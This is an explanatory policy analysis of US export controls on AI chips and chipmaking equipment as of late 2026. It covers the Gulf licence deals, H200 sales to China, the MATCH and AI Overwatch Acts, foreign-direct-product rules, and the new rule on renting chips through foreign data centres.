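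In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS also promised a replacement. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

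### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and they still needed them after the United States decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so they negotiated. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced a campus for AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and networking are included, so the chips allowed under the basic Tier 2 cap would have used about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the campus's planned capacity.

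The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones, to protect American technology from diversion, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. With the investment term, the United States is using access to its technology as leverage. The term has little to do with keeping chips away from China, and it favours rich countries.

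In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as one B300, each company's limit is equivalent to about 124,000 H100s. That is two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire Tier 2 country by the end of 2027 without assurances or approved operators.

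These deals are easier to adapt than a quota, since officials can release chips in stages and stop if something goes wrong. They are also harder for anyone else to judge. BIS had published detailed conditions for approved operators, including requirements for windows, and any company could read them before applying. The next country to negotiate a licence has no such guide, and Congress and the public cannot easily compare what the government asked for with what it got.

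### H200s for China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government. According to JD Supra, two measures followed in January 2026: a BIS rule on licences and a tariff under Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions on national security grounds.

Before the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse applications. It now decides case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions. The bureau can still refuse an application that meets these criteria.

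The change applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, so the same company can have a better chance of getting a licence for one in Shanghai.

Before export, a laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample it selects from each batch. Testing should catch a seller that ships a stronger chip under a weaker chip's name, but it does not track what happens to the chips in China.

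The volume cap limits exports of each product to half of its American sales, measured by total TPP since the product first went on sale. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could export 500,000. A product's cap will stop growing as American customers move to newer chips. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero, so the rule gives Nvidia little reason to design another such chip.

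The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military or weapons use. It has to describe how the buyer screens its cloud customers and name any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, it needs BIS's agreement to pass on model weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the application. The exporter only has to describe the buyer's physical security arrangements. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required an approved operator in India to pass an annual outside audit against a published standard.

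The Federal Register text of the BIS rule does not include the 25% payment. ECRA forbids BIS from charging a fee to consider a licence application, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government instead collects the money as an import tariff. It can do this because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and the testing requirement brings each shipment into the United States before it goes to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same chip performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

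Paying the government for an export licence does not reduce the military risk of a sale. It may even weaken the controls, because a government that earns money from each licence has a reason to approve more of them. Nvidia and AMD set a precedent in August 2025, when they agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from weaker chips sold in China.

Sales started slowly. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year under the new policy, but a licence does not help if the buyer's government objects. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites a report that White House AI adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the chip. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them. BIS keeps licence applications confidential,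 so later figures have to come from the companies or trade data.

### Selling to a rival to keep it dependent

President Trump defended the H200 policy as good for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology.

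The argument for letting Chinese companies buy good American chips is that most would then put off switching to Huawei's, because developers have spent years writing programs for Nvidia's chips and moving that software takes time and causes errors. Huawei would lose revenue and the customers who would find faults in its products. Nvidia would earn money for its next generation of chips, and Washington could still threaten to cut off sales.

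Chips are a poor means of control once the buyer has them. A delivered H200 will keep running for years whatever Washington decides, and models already trained on it will still work. By contrast, when Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, users lost access immediately. With chips, Washington can only threaten to withhold future shipments, spare parts and software updates, which works slowly and gives the buyer time to prepare.

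Dependence also gives the buyer a reason to reduce it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country producing AI models can withdraw access within days, regardless of alliances, and they advise other governments to negotiate guarantees, pool their resources and keep open-weight models as a hedge. If that advice is sound for Britain, China has even more reason to apply it to chips. Within weeks of Lutnick's remark, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20.

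The two sides disagree most about whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. At present they probably add to China's total, as IFP argues, because Huawei makes so few. If Huawei could supply the whole market, each H200 sold in China would replace a Huawei sale. The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips would then be stronger, provided that Beijing still let Chinese companies buy them.

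The policy's aims also conflict over how many chips to sell. A few thousand H200s would neither keep Chinese developers loyal to Nvidia nor take much business from Huawei, but enough chips to do both would give China a large amount of computing power. For comparison, 100,000 H200s have the same TPP as the AI Diffusion Rule's highest cap for a Tier 2 country whose government gave security assurances.

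Selling therefore makes more sense to someone who expects the contest to last decades and be decided by market share, but looks reckless to someone who thinks the next two or three years of AI development will matter most. Officials rarely say which forecast they are relying on.

### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS opened the way for H200 sales with a rule that took effect on the day it was published, and it could do the same for a stronger chip. The AI Overwatch Act would limit that freedom. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the bill, led by Senator Jim Banks, aims to stop sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation after the H200 and includes the B300.

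BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences for chips with a TPP above 21,000. The B30A, the reduced Blackwell chip proposed for China, would have a TPP of about 28,000. The Act's immediate effect would therefore be to write into law a policy that officials can now change. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that H200 sales would still be possible case by case. For 18 months, the result would be much like a limit set one generation behind the best American chips.

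Supporters attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They had tried this before with the Gain AI Act, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got it removed from that year's defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to countries of concern, and BIS later included a similar condition in its H200 policy.

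The 2026 defence bill met difficulties unrelated to chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow 2026) describes senators' plans in mid-July to add the AI Overwatch Act and two other export control bills. The Chinese embassy objected that this would disrupt supply chains. That same week, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

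Support for the chip provisions grew in November, after reports linked Nvidia's leadership to a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favoured limits and saw a consensus forming, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval needed to add the three bills to the package.

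The final House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 8 December. The Business Times reported on 9 December that it included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking chips, and the Match Act, which covers allied sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress was on course to pass the package within days, but it had not yet become law.

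## Foreign-made goods and the problem of getting allies to join

An export control achieves little when another country sells the same product. Suppose country A sells 100 chipmaking machines a year to a buyer it distrusts, and country B makes a similar machine. If A stops selling and B replaces 80 of the machines, the buyer loses only 20, and A gives up five sales for every machine it keeps from the buyer. If B also refuses to sell, the buyer loses all 100, but B gives up 80 sales a year that it could make by approving the licences.

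If B refuses to sell, it loses 80 sales but keeps 80 machines out of the buyer's factories. That is worthwhile if B expects those factories to supply weapons aimed at it, but not if it thinks the danger falls mainly on A. B may also suspect that A will relax its own ban later and take the customers back.

The United States is often in A's position. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are among the leading makers of machines that etch, coat and inspect chips, but Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with them. America has no large manufacturer of lithography machines, so a ban on American exports would leave ASML and its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon free to sell theirs. The American government has tried agreeing on common lists with other governments, rewarding those that match its list, claiming legal authority over foreign-made machines and, most recently,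 threatening governments that refuse to cooperate.

### Common lists by consensus

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep one list of arms and another of dual-use items. Their experts discuss proposals during the year, and a plenary meeting, normally in December, adopts the changes. The lists have legal force in a member country only once it writes them into its own law. For example, Wassenaar's entry 3.B.1, on chipmaking equipment, appears as 3B001 in both the American and European lists.

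Members decide their own licences and, unlike CoCom members, cannot veto each other's sales. They report certain refusals to one another, and a member is supposed to tell the group if it approves a sensitive sale that another has recently refused. In the example, A would learn that B had taken over its sales, but B would not have broken any rule.

Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists takes the consent of every member, including Russia. Since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been a main target of Western controls and has had little reason to help extend them. Proposals to control quantum computers and newer chipmaking equipment have failed for lack of consensus. Older entries still apply, including the one covering ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so Wassenaar is more useful as a record of past agreements than as a way to respond to new technology. Neither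 China nor Taiwan is a member, although Taiwan applies similar lists.

The US government has also put less effort into the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, BIS has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar and reduced its working contacts with foreign governments. Many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements have left the agency.

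### Matching national lists

Governments that supported the blocked proposals have been adding nearly identical items to their national control lists. Spain did so in 2023, and France, the United Kingdom and Canada followed in 2024. No treaty requires these additions, and Russia cannot block them.

In September 2024 BIS added similar items to the US list, including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and required a licence to send them almost anywhere. It also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls for countries with equivalent controls, and it publishes a table of the countries eligible for each item. If a country has equivalent controls on quantum computers, an American company can ship one there without applying for a licence, but the same country may not qualify for chipmaking equipment.

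The exception rewards a government with easier access to American goods, but this does not make up for the 80 sales country B gives up in the example. It therefore works best with governments that already want to join. Even when two countries' lists match, so that both require a licence for the same machine, one can approve a sale that the other refuses.

EU member states must fit such measures into Regulation 2021/821, which divides responsibility for export controls between them and the EU. The regulation's common control list, Annex I, applies throughout the EU. The European Commission updates it, mostly to follow the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods. National authorities decide on licences, and the Commission cannot overrule them. However, before approving a sale, a member state must consult any other member that has refused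 an essentially identical one.

Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control items missing from Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission publishes these national controls, and Article 10 lets other member states require licences for the same items. In 2025 the Commission added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to Annex I, even though the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had not agreed to control them. But the EU has no equivalent of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, so the Dutch government faces American pressure over lithography and any Chinese retaliation.

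### The Dutch and Japanese machine controls

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. The dispute is mainly about deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. Chipmakers can still produce fine features with them through multi-patterning, exposing the same layer several times with a slight offset. The exposures must line up to within a few nanometres, so the rules for DUV machines include a limit on alignment error, or overlay.

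In July 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, with simpler procedures for 42 friendly countries and territories. The order did not name China. The Netherlands followed on 1 September 2023 with a national order on ASML's newer DUV machines and some other equipment. The Dutch order covered DUV machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, which left out two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

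Both governments can control items outside the Wassenaar list, as the 2023 orders show, although CSIS states that they cannot. Each has to follow its own legal procedure, and both would rather act with other governments.

Washington wanted the two older ASML models covered as well. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over DUV machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to advanced logic-chip factories in China, however little American content they had. The claim included an exception, still in the BIS *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, for machines that the country first exporting them has put on an export control list.

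In September 2024 the Dutch government added the two models to its own order, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for those licences. The Dutch regained control over the licensing decisions by adopting the American restriction. Chinese chipmakers had been buying what they could, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024.

### One machine under two rules

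The general US claim of authority over foreign-made goods rests on the de minimis rule, which is based on what a product contains, and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which is based on how it was made.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made machine is not subject to US export controls if controlled American parts make up 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and Cuba. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, a part counts toward the limit only if it would itself need a licence for the destination.

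Take an invented etching machine, built in South Korea and sold for $20 million to a factory in Shanghai that makes advanced chips. It contains American parts worth $4 million, but only half of them by value would need a licence for China:

Controlled US content = $2 million ÷ $20 million = 10%

The machine passes the ordinary test. Since December 2024, however, BIS has controlled certain types of chipmaking machine going to China if they contain any American chip, even one on the control board that costs a few dollars. The Korean company could respond by removing every American part and fitting a Taiwanese chip instead.

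The machine would then come under the Foreign Direct Product Rule. This is really a family of rules, and in August 2026 the regulations contained eleven. Each combines a description of the product with a destination, use or buyer, and a foreign product has to match both. The version for chipmaking equipment covers listed types of machine that depend on American technology in any of these ways:

- The manufacturer used certain controlled American technology or software to make the machine.
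- The machine came from a factory whose major equipment is a product of American technology.
- The machine contains a part, such as a chip, from a factory of that kind.

The seller must also know, or have reason to know, that the machine is going to China or another arms-embargoed country. The Taiwanese chip on the control board meets the third condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security found American tools so common in chip factories that it tells exporters to presume any chip was made with at least one. Since nearly every modern machine contains a chip, the rule is limited mainly by the type of machine and its destination.

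The Korean company therefore needs a US licence to sell a machine with no American parts. A Dutch company would not need one to sell the same machine, because BIS exempts sellers in 33 countries unless they have a parent company in an arms-embargoed country. The list in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* includes the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan.

| Invented machine | Under the de minimis rule | Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule | US licence for China |
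|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, with one American chip | subject to US law | subject to US law | required |
| Korean, with only a Taiwanese chip | outside US law | subject to US law | required |
| Dutch, with only a Taiwanese chip | outside US law | subject to US law | not required |

BIS said it exempted these countries because their governments belong to groups such as Wassenaar and have the legal power to control the machines. But South Korea, which is not exempt, also belongs to Wassenaar, so membership cannot be the whole explanation. A country can still earn the exemption by adopting equivalent controls, which gives it another incentive to match American controls.

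A separate Foreign Direct Product Rule covers a wider range of equipment for Chinese chipmakers that BIS has marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. In December 2024 the rule applied only to those companies. By August 2026 it also applied to any factory in China that makes advanced logic or memory chips, so a chipmaker can no longer avoid it just by moving production to a new company.

### Foundries and unapproved designers

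The Foreign Direct Product Rule is also how the United States controls AI chips from Taiwan. Its advanced computing version covers 3A090 chips made with American technology, whatever their destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. However, a foundry can apply the rule only if it knows what it is making.

In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 through an earlier Foreign Direct Product Rule. Another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, had reportedly ordered the die from TSMC, but it denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

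In January 2025, three months after that discovery, BIS began presuming that advanced processors fall under 3A090.a. Suppose an unapproved designer orders a 7-nanometre chip and tells the foundry that it is for cars. Previously, the foundry could rely on that description unless it had reason to doubt it. Now it needs a US licence to send the chip to China, unless it can overcome the presumption.

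This closes the gap that Huawei apparently used, because a false description no longer helps the customer. But honest designers also have to prove their case. A large company can get BIS approval and spread the cost over many products, but a foundry may prefer not to take an order from a start-up with one chip.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress proposed to turn pressure on allies into a legal timetable. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, applies to friendly countries that produce the chipmaking equipment it covers. As introduced, it sets these steps:

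| Time after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | US officials begin negotiating with the supplier countries |
| 60 days | Officials list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls should cover |
| 90 days | Officials tell Congress which countries have not matched the controls |
| 150 days | Officials certify that every supplier has matched them, or extend US controls to exports from those that have not |
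| Up to 240 days | The latest deadline if officials use the single 90-day waiver |
| 5 years | The Act expires |

To get the waiver, officials would have to certify that an ally is already taking concrete steps and report how they are preventing China from stockpiling machines during the delay.

US officials could enforce the Act by claiming authority over the foreign machines, restricting the American components inside them, or both. Restricting components, such as the light sources ASML makes in San Diego for its lithography machines, does not require a foreign court or government to accept the American legal claim. In the example of A and B, A can now stop B from making many of the 80 replacement machines, so B loses the sales whether or not it joins. B can regain control over its own exports by matching A's restrictions, because the Act lets officials lift the American controls on a country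 that does. If the country later weakens its rules, officials must reimpose the American controls within 60 days.

American and allied controls still differ most over servicing machines already in China. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories, even models they could no longer sell there. The United States has restricted its citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China since October 2022. The MATCH Act would require a licence to service equipment at the listed factories, and officials would refuse it.

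FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, says China has imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used multi-patterning to make advanced chips with them. It argues that these machines need constant attention from the manufacturer's engineers, so a servicing ban could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. The timing is uncertain, because Chinese factories can stockpile spare parts, strip some machines to repair others and train their own technicians. Still, a lithography machine needs regular adjustment and new parts, unlike a delivered H200, so servicing gives the supplier's government leverage long after the sale.

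CSIS warns that a sudden cutoff would also reduce output at CXMT and YMTC, China's two main memory chipmakers, which rely heavily on ASML equipment. Memory prices had already risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and CSIS expected data centres to account for 70% of demand that year. According to Stan's *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (2026), the version of the Act in the December defence bill exempts foreign-owned factories in China. That would protect the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, but not CXMT or YMTC.

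CSIS also argues that further bans would speed up China's effort to make its own machines. Beijing had already told chip factories in December 2025 to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, yet Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. The MATCH Act might therefore add little to that effort. CSIS's stronger argument is that a supplier loses influence when it stops supplying, so the United States and its allies may be able to use a servicing ban effectively only once.

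### Whose decision it is

Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch government called the Act's reach unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Act went "way too far", and in December he flew to Washington to lobby against it. According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, thinks allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

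Chinese state media have publicised the split. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and quotes the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, as saying in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export control decisions. These objections are mostly about who decides Dutch export controls. The Dutch government already refuses some sales to China, and it could accept many of the same restrictions if it chose them itself.

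The Netherlands also has money at stake. China provided 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS, compared with about 16% from the United States. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The country has also recently faced Chinese retaliation. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the rule that November for a year. CSIS says pressure from the rule partly led the Dutch government to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China's response disrupted supply chains widely enough to shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

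The United States argues in reply that if an American company cannot sell a machine to a Chinese factory, a foreign company should not be able to use American technology to supply the same factory. BIS made this argument when it issued its 2024 rules on foreign machines, and said that Chinese companies were still buying foreign equipment that depended on American tools, software or technology. Supporters of the MATCH Act add a commercial argument. Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) presents the act as a way to level the playing field for American companies, which are in country A's position because they lose sales to competitors and the buyer still gets the machines.

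This reply is convincing for a machine with an American light source, because the United States can reasonably attach conditions to a part it supplies. It is much weaker for a machine whose only American connection is a chip made in Taiwan with a Californian tool. That reasoning could extend US law to almost any electronic product in the world, and its reach is narrower only because BIS limits it to certain machines and destinations. China has since modeled rules on the American ones, so allied companies may face extraterritorial claims from both countries.

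Washington's better argument is that negotiation has been slow. Nearly two years passed between the American controls of October 2022 and the Dutch order on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and the Dutch government acted only after BIS had claimed authority over those machines. But that slowness is also an argument against the MATCH Act's deadline. After October 2022, Japan took 289 days to bring its first controls into force and the Netherlands took 329, even though both governments were cooperating. The Act allows 150 days, or 240 with the waiver. Unless the allies moved much faster than before, the American controls would apply before the allied controls were ready.

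## Renting chips through foreign data centres

A company in Beijing that cannot buy H100s can still rent them from a data centre in Malaysia. It can upload its training data, run the job on the operator's chips and download the finished model. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the operator still owns them. In early November 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) described this as generally legal, as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

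### Why renting was not an export

Under the EAR, an export happens when someone sends an item out of the United States or releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. A company that rents a chip receives only the results of its own calculations, not the chip or its design. BIS applied this definition to cloud computing in three advisory opinions, letters that answer a company's question about a particular set of facts. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes them.

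In 2009 BIS decided that a company supplying computing power is not the exporter of the data its customers produce with it. In 2011 it added that the provider therefore needs no deemed export licence for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data. In a 2014 opinion, BIS said that a customer who runs a program online without downloading it has not received an export of software. According to Latham & Watkins, this let the online software industry grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat each customer's use as a possible export.

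None of the opinions was about AI chips, and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud, but their reasoning applied to AI chips too. After October 2022 a Chinese company needed a licence to receive an A100 but not to rent one. The guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains, left this gap open. A subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy the chips but could rent them from a data centre there without one. The one partial exception was BIS's warning in May 2025 that a licence might be necessary if a supplier knew that a data centre would use its chips to train models for Chinese weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

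Chinese companies made heavy use of the gap. In 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud companies. It also counted about 3 gigawatts of data centres under construction in Malaysia alone. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of smuggling, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A rule on renting can affect only the rented chips, and the split between rented and smuggled chips is uncertain.

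By 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, had described the cloud as "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls. The US government's interest in this route grew after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent the chips they cannot buy.

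### How the November 2026 rule reaches a rental

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies from certain countries. This controls rentals indirectly, through shipments of chips, although BIS could have declared that renting a chip is itself an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule does not entirely overturn the earlier opinions but leaves much less room to rely on them.

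The relevant customers are companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as chips under 3A090, servers under 4A090, ".z" products that contain such chips, and the associated software and technology. The list does not include high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

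The seller's knowledge matters, and under the Export Administration Regulations it includes being aware that something is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer knowledge when a company deliberately ignores the signs, so a server maker cannot protect itself by not asking who the tenants are. BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

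The control also applies after the chips have arrived. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers, and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen. The EAR treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator needs a US licence before renting them out. It needs the licence even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

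The rule also has no de minimis exemption, so the chips remain subject to it whatever product a foreign manufacturer builds them into. Few servers would have passed the ordinary 25% test anyway, because AI chips usually account for most of a server's cost.

BIS left out commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. This exception is valuable to a company like ByteDance but hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and a data centre operator often cannot see what its customers are running.

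### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The rule treats computing power as significant once it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives the largest number a data centre can provide to these customers without passing the limit:

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 214 |

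Nvidia sells its newest chips in racks of 72, so under the limit a data centre could provide two full racks of B300s but not three. The 758 H100s would draw about one megawatt, compared with the gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction in Malaysia. The limit is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer purchase each year without a licence.

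Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. A commercial AI data centre with fewer than 758 H100s is indeed hardly worth building, but only computing power for customers from the listed countries counts towards the limit, so a large operator can still rent those customers a few hundred chips. The wording refers to companies in the plural, which suggests that BIS adds such customers together. If so, renting 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese start-ups would put the operator over the limit.

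A few hundred chips can still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million H800 hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 758 of them could repeat the training in about five months, compared with about two months for the 2,048 that DeepSeek used. Leading developers now train on far larger clusters, so a company under the limit would stay well behind them but could still train models.

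An operator might try to stay under the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several sites. The rule therefore adds together "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count those sites as one, and to consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

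The rule apparently does not add together rentals from unconnected operators in this way. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators, for a total of 7,000. Without fast links between the sites, these chips would be of little use for training one large model, but they would be good enough for inference, where each site can hold its own copy of a finished model and answer users separately. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference, which fits BIS's stated aim that companies from countries of concern not train advanced models on American chips. Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of that firm's analysis.

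### Whose headquarters counts

A customer is covered if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in one of the listed countries. ByteDance's subsidiaries in Singapore or London are therefore covered, while an independent company founded by Chinese engineers in California is not. The rule covers computing power supplied "for" such a company as well as "to" it, apparently to catch middlemen who rent chips in their own name and pass them on.

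A new company's headquarters are harder to check than a famous one's. A start-up registered in Singapore with two local employees, Chinese investors and an engineering team in Hangzhou could honestly give a Singapore address, yet its real headquarters might be in Hangzhou. The duty to look into indirect ownership and control is meant to reveal such cases, but a minority investment from China does not by itself mean that a company is headquartered there. A cautious data centre operator will probably turn such customers away, including some that the rule was never meant to stop.

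### Five countries that now need licences

The other main part of the rule depends on where the data centre is. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

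The requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says that companies must file monthly reports to use this exclusion. It does not release an American operator from the rule on Chinese customers. Some invented examples show how the two requirements fit together:

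| Data centre | H100s for Chinese companies | US licence for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese operator in Osaka | 500 | not required |
| Japanese operator in Osaka | 1,000 | required because of the customers |
| Malaysian operator in Johor | none | required because of the country |
| American operator in Johor | none | not required if reported |
| American operator in Johor | 1,000 | required because of the customers |
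| American operator in Texas | 1,000 | not required, since no export takes place |

The exclusion has a security rationale, because US authorities can inspect and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. It also gives American companies a large commercial advantage. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers has to wait for a licence before it can receive chips, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not.

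The list of five countries replaces the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. BIS has removed most of that rule from the regulations, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights, but the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception remains. Buyers in Poland and India no longer have to wonder whether the old quotas might return, though those in Singapore face a licence requirement with no published quota to plan around.

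The host countries worry mainly about investment. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), published in Singapore the day after BIS released the rule, discusses what the rule could mean for the region's booming data-centre industry. Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market for advanced chips, and expects the rule to hurt both the industry's financiers and its Chinese tenants. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that large data centres were also being built in Brazil, the Middle East and India, which is not among the five.

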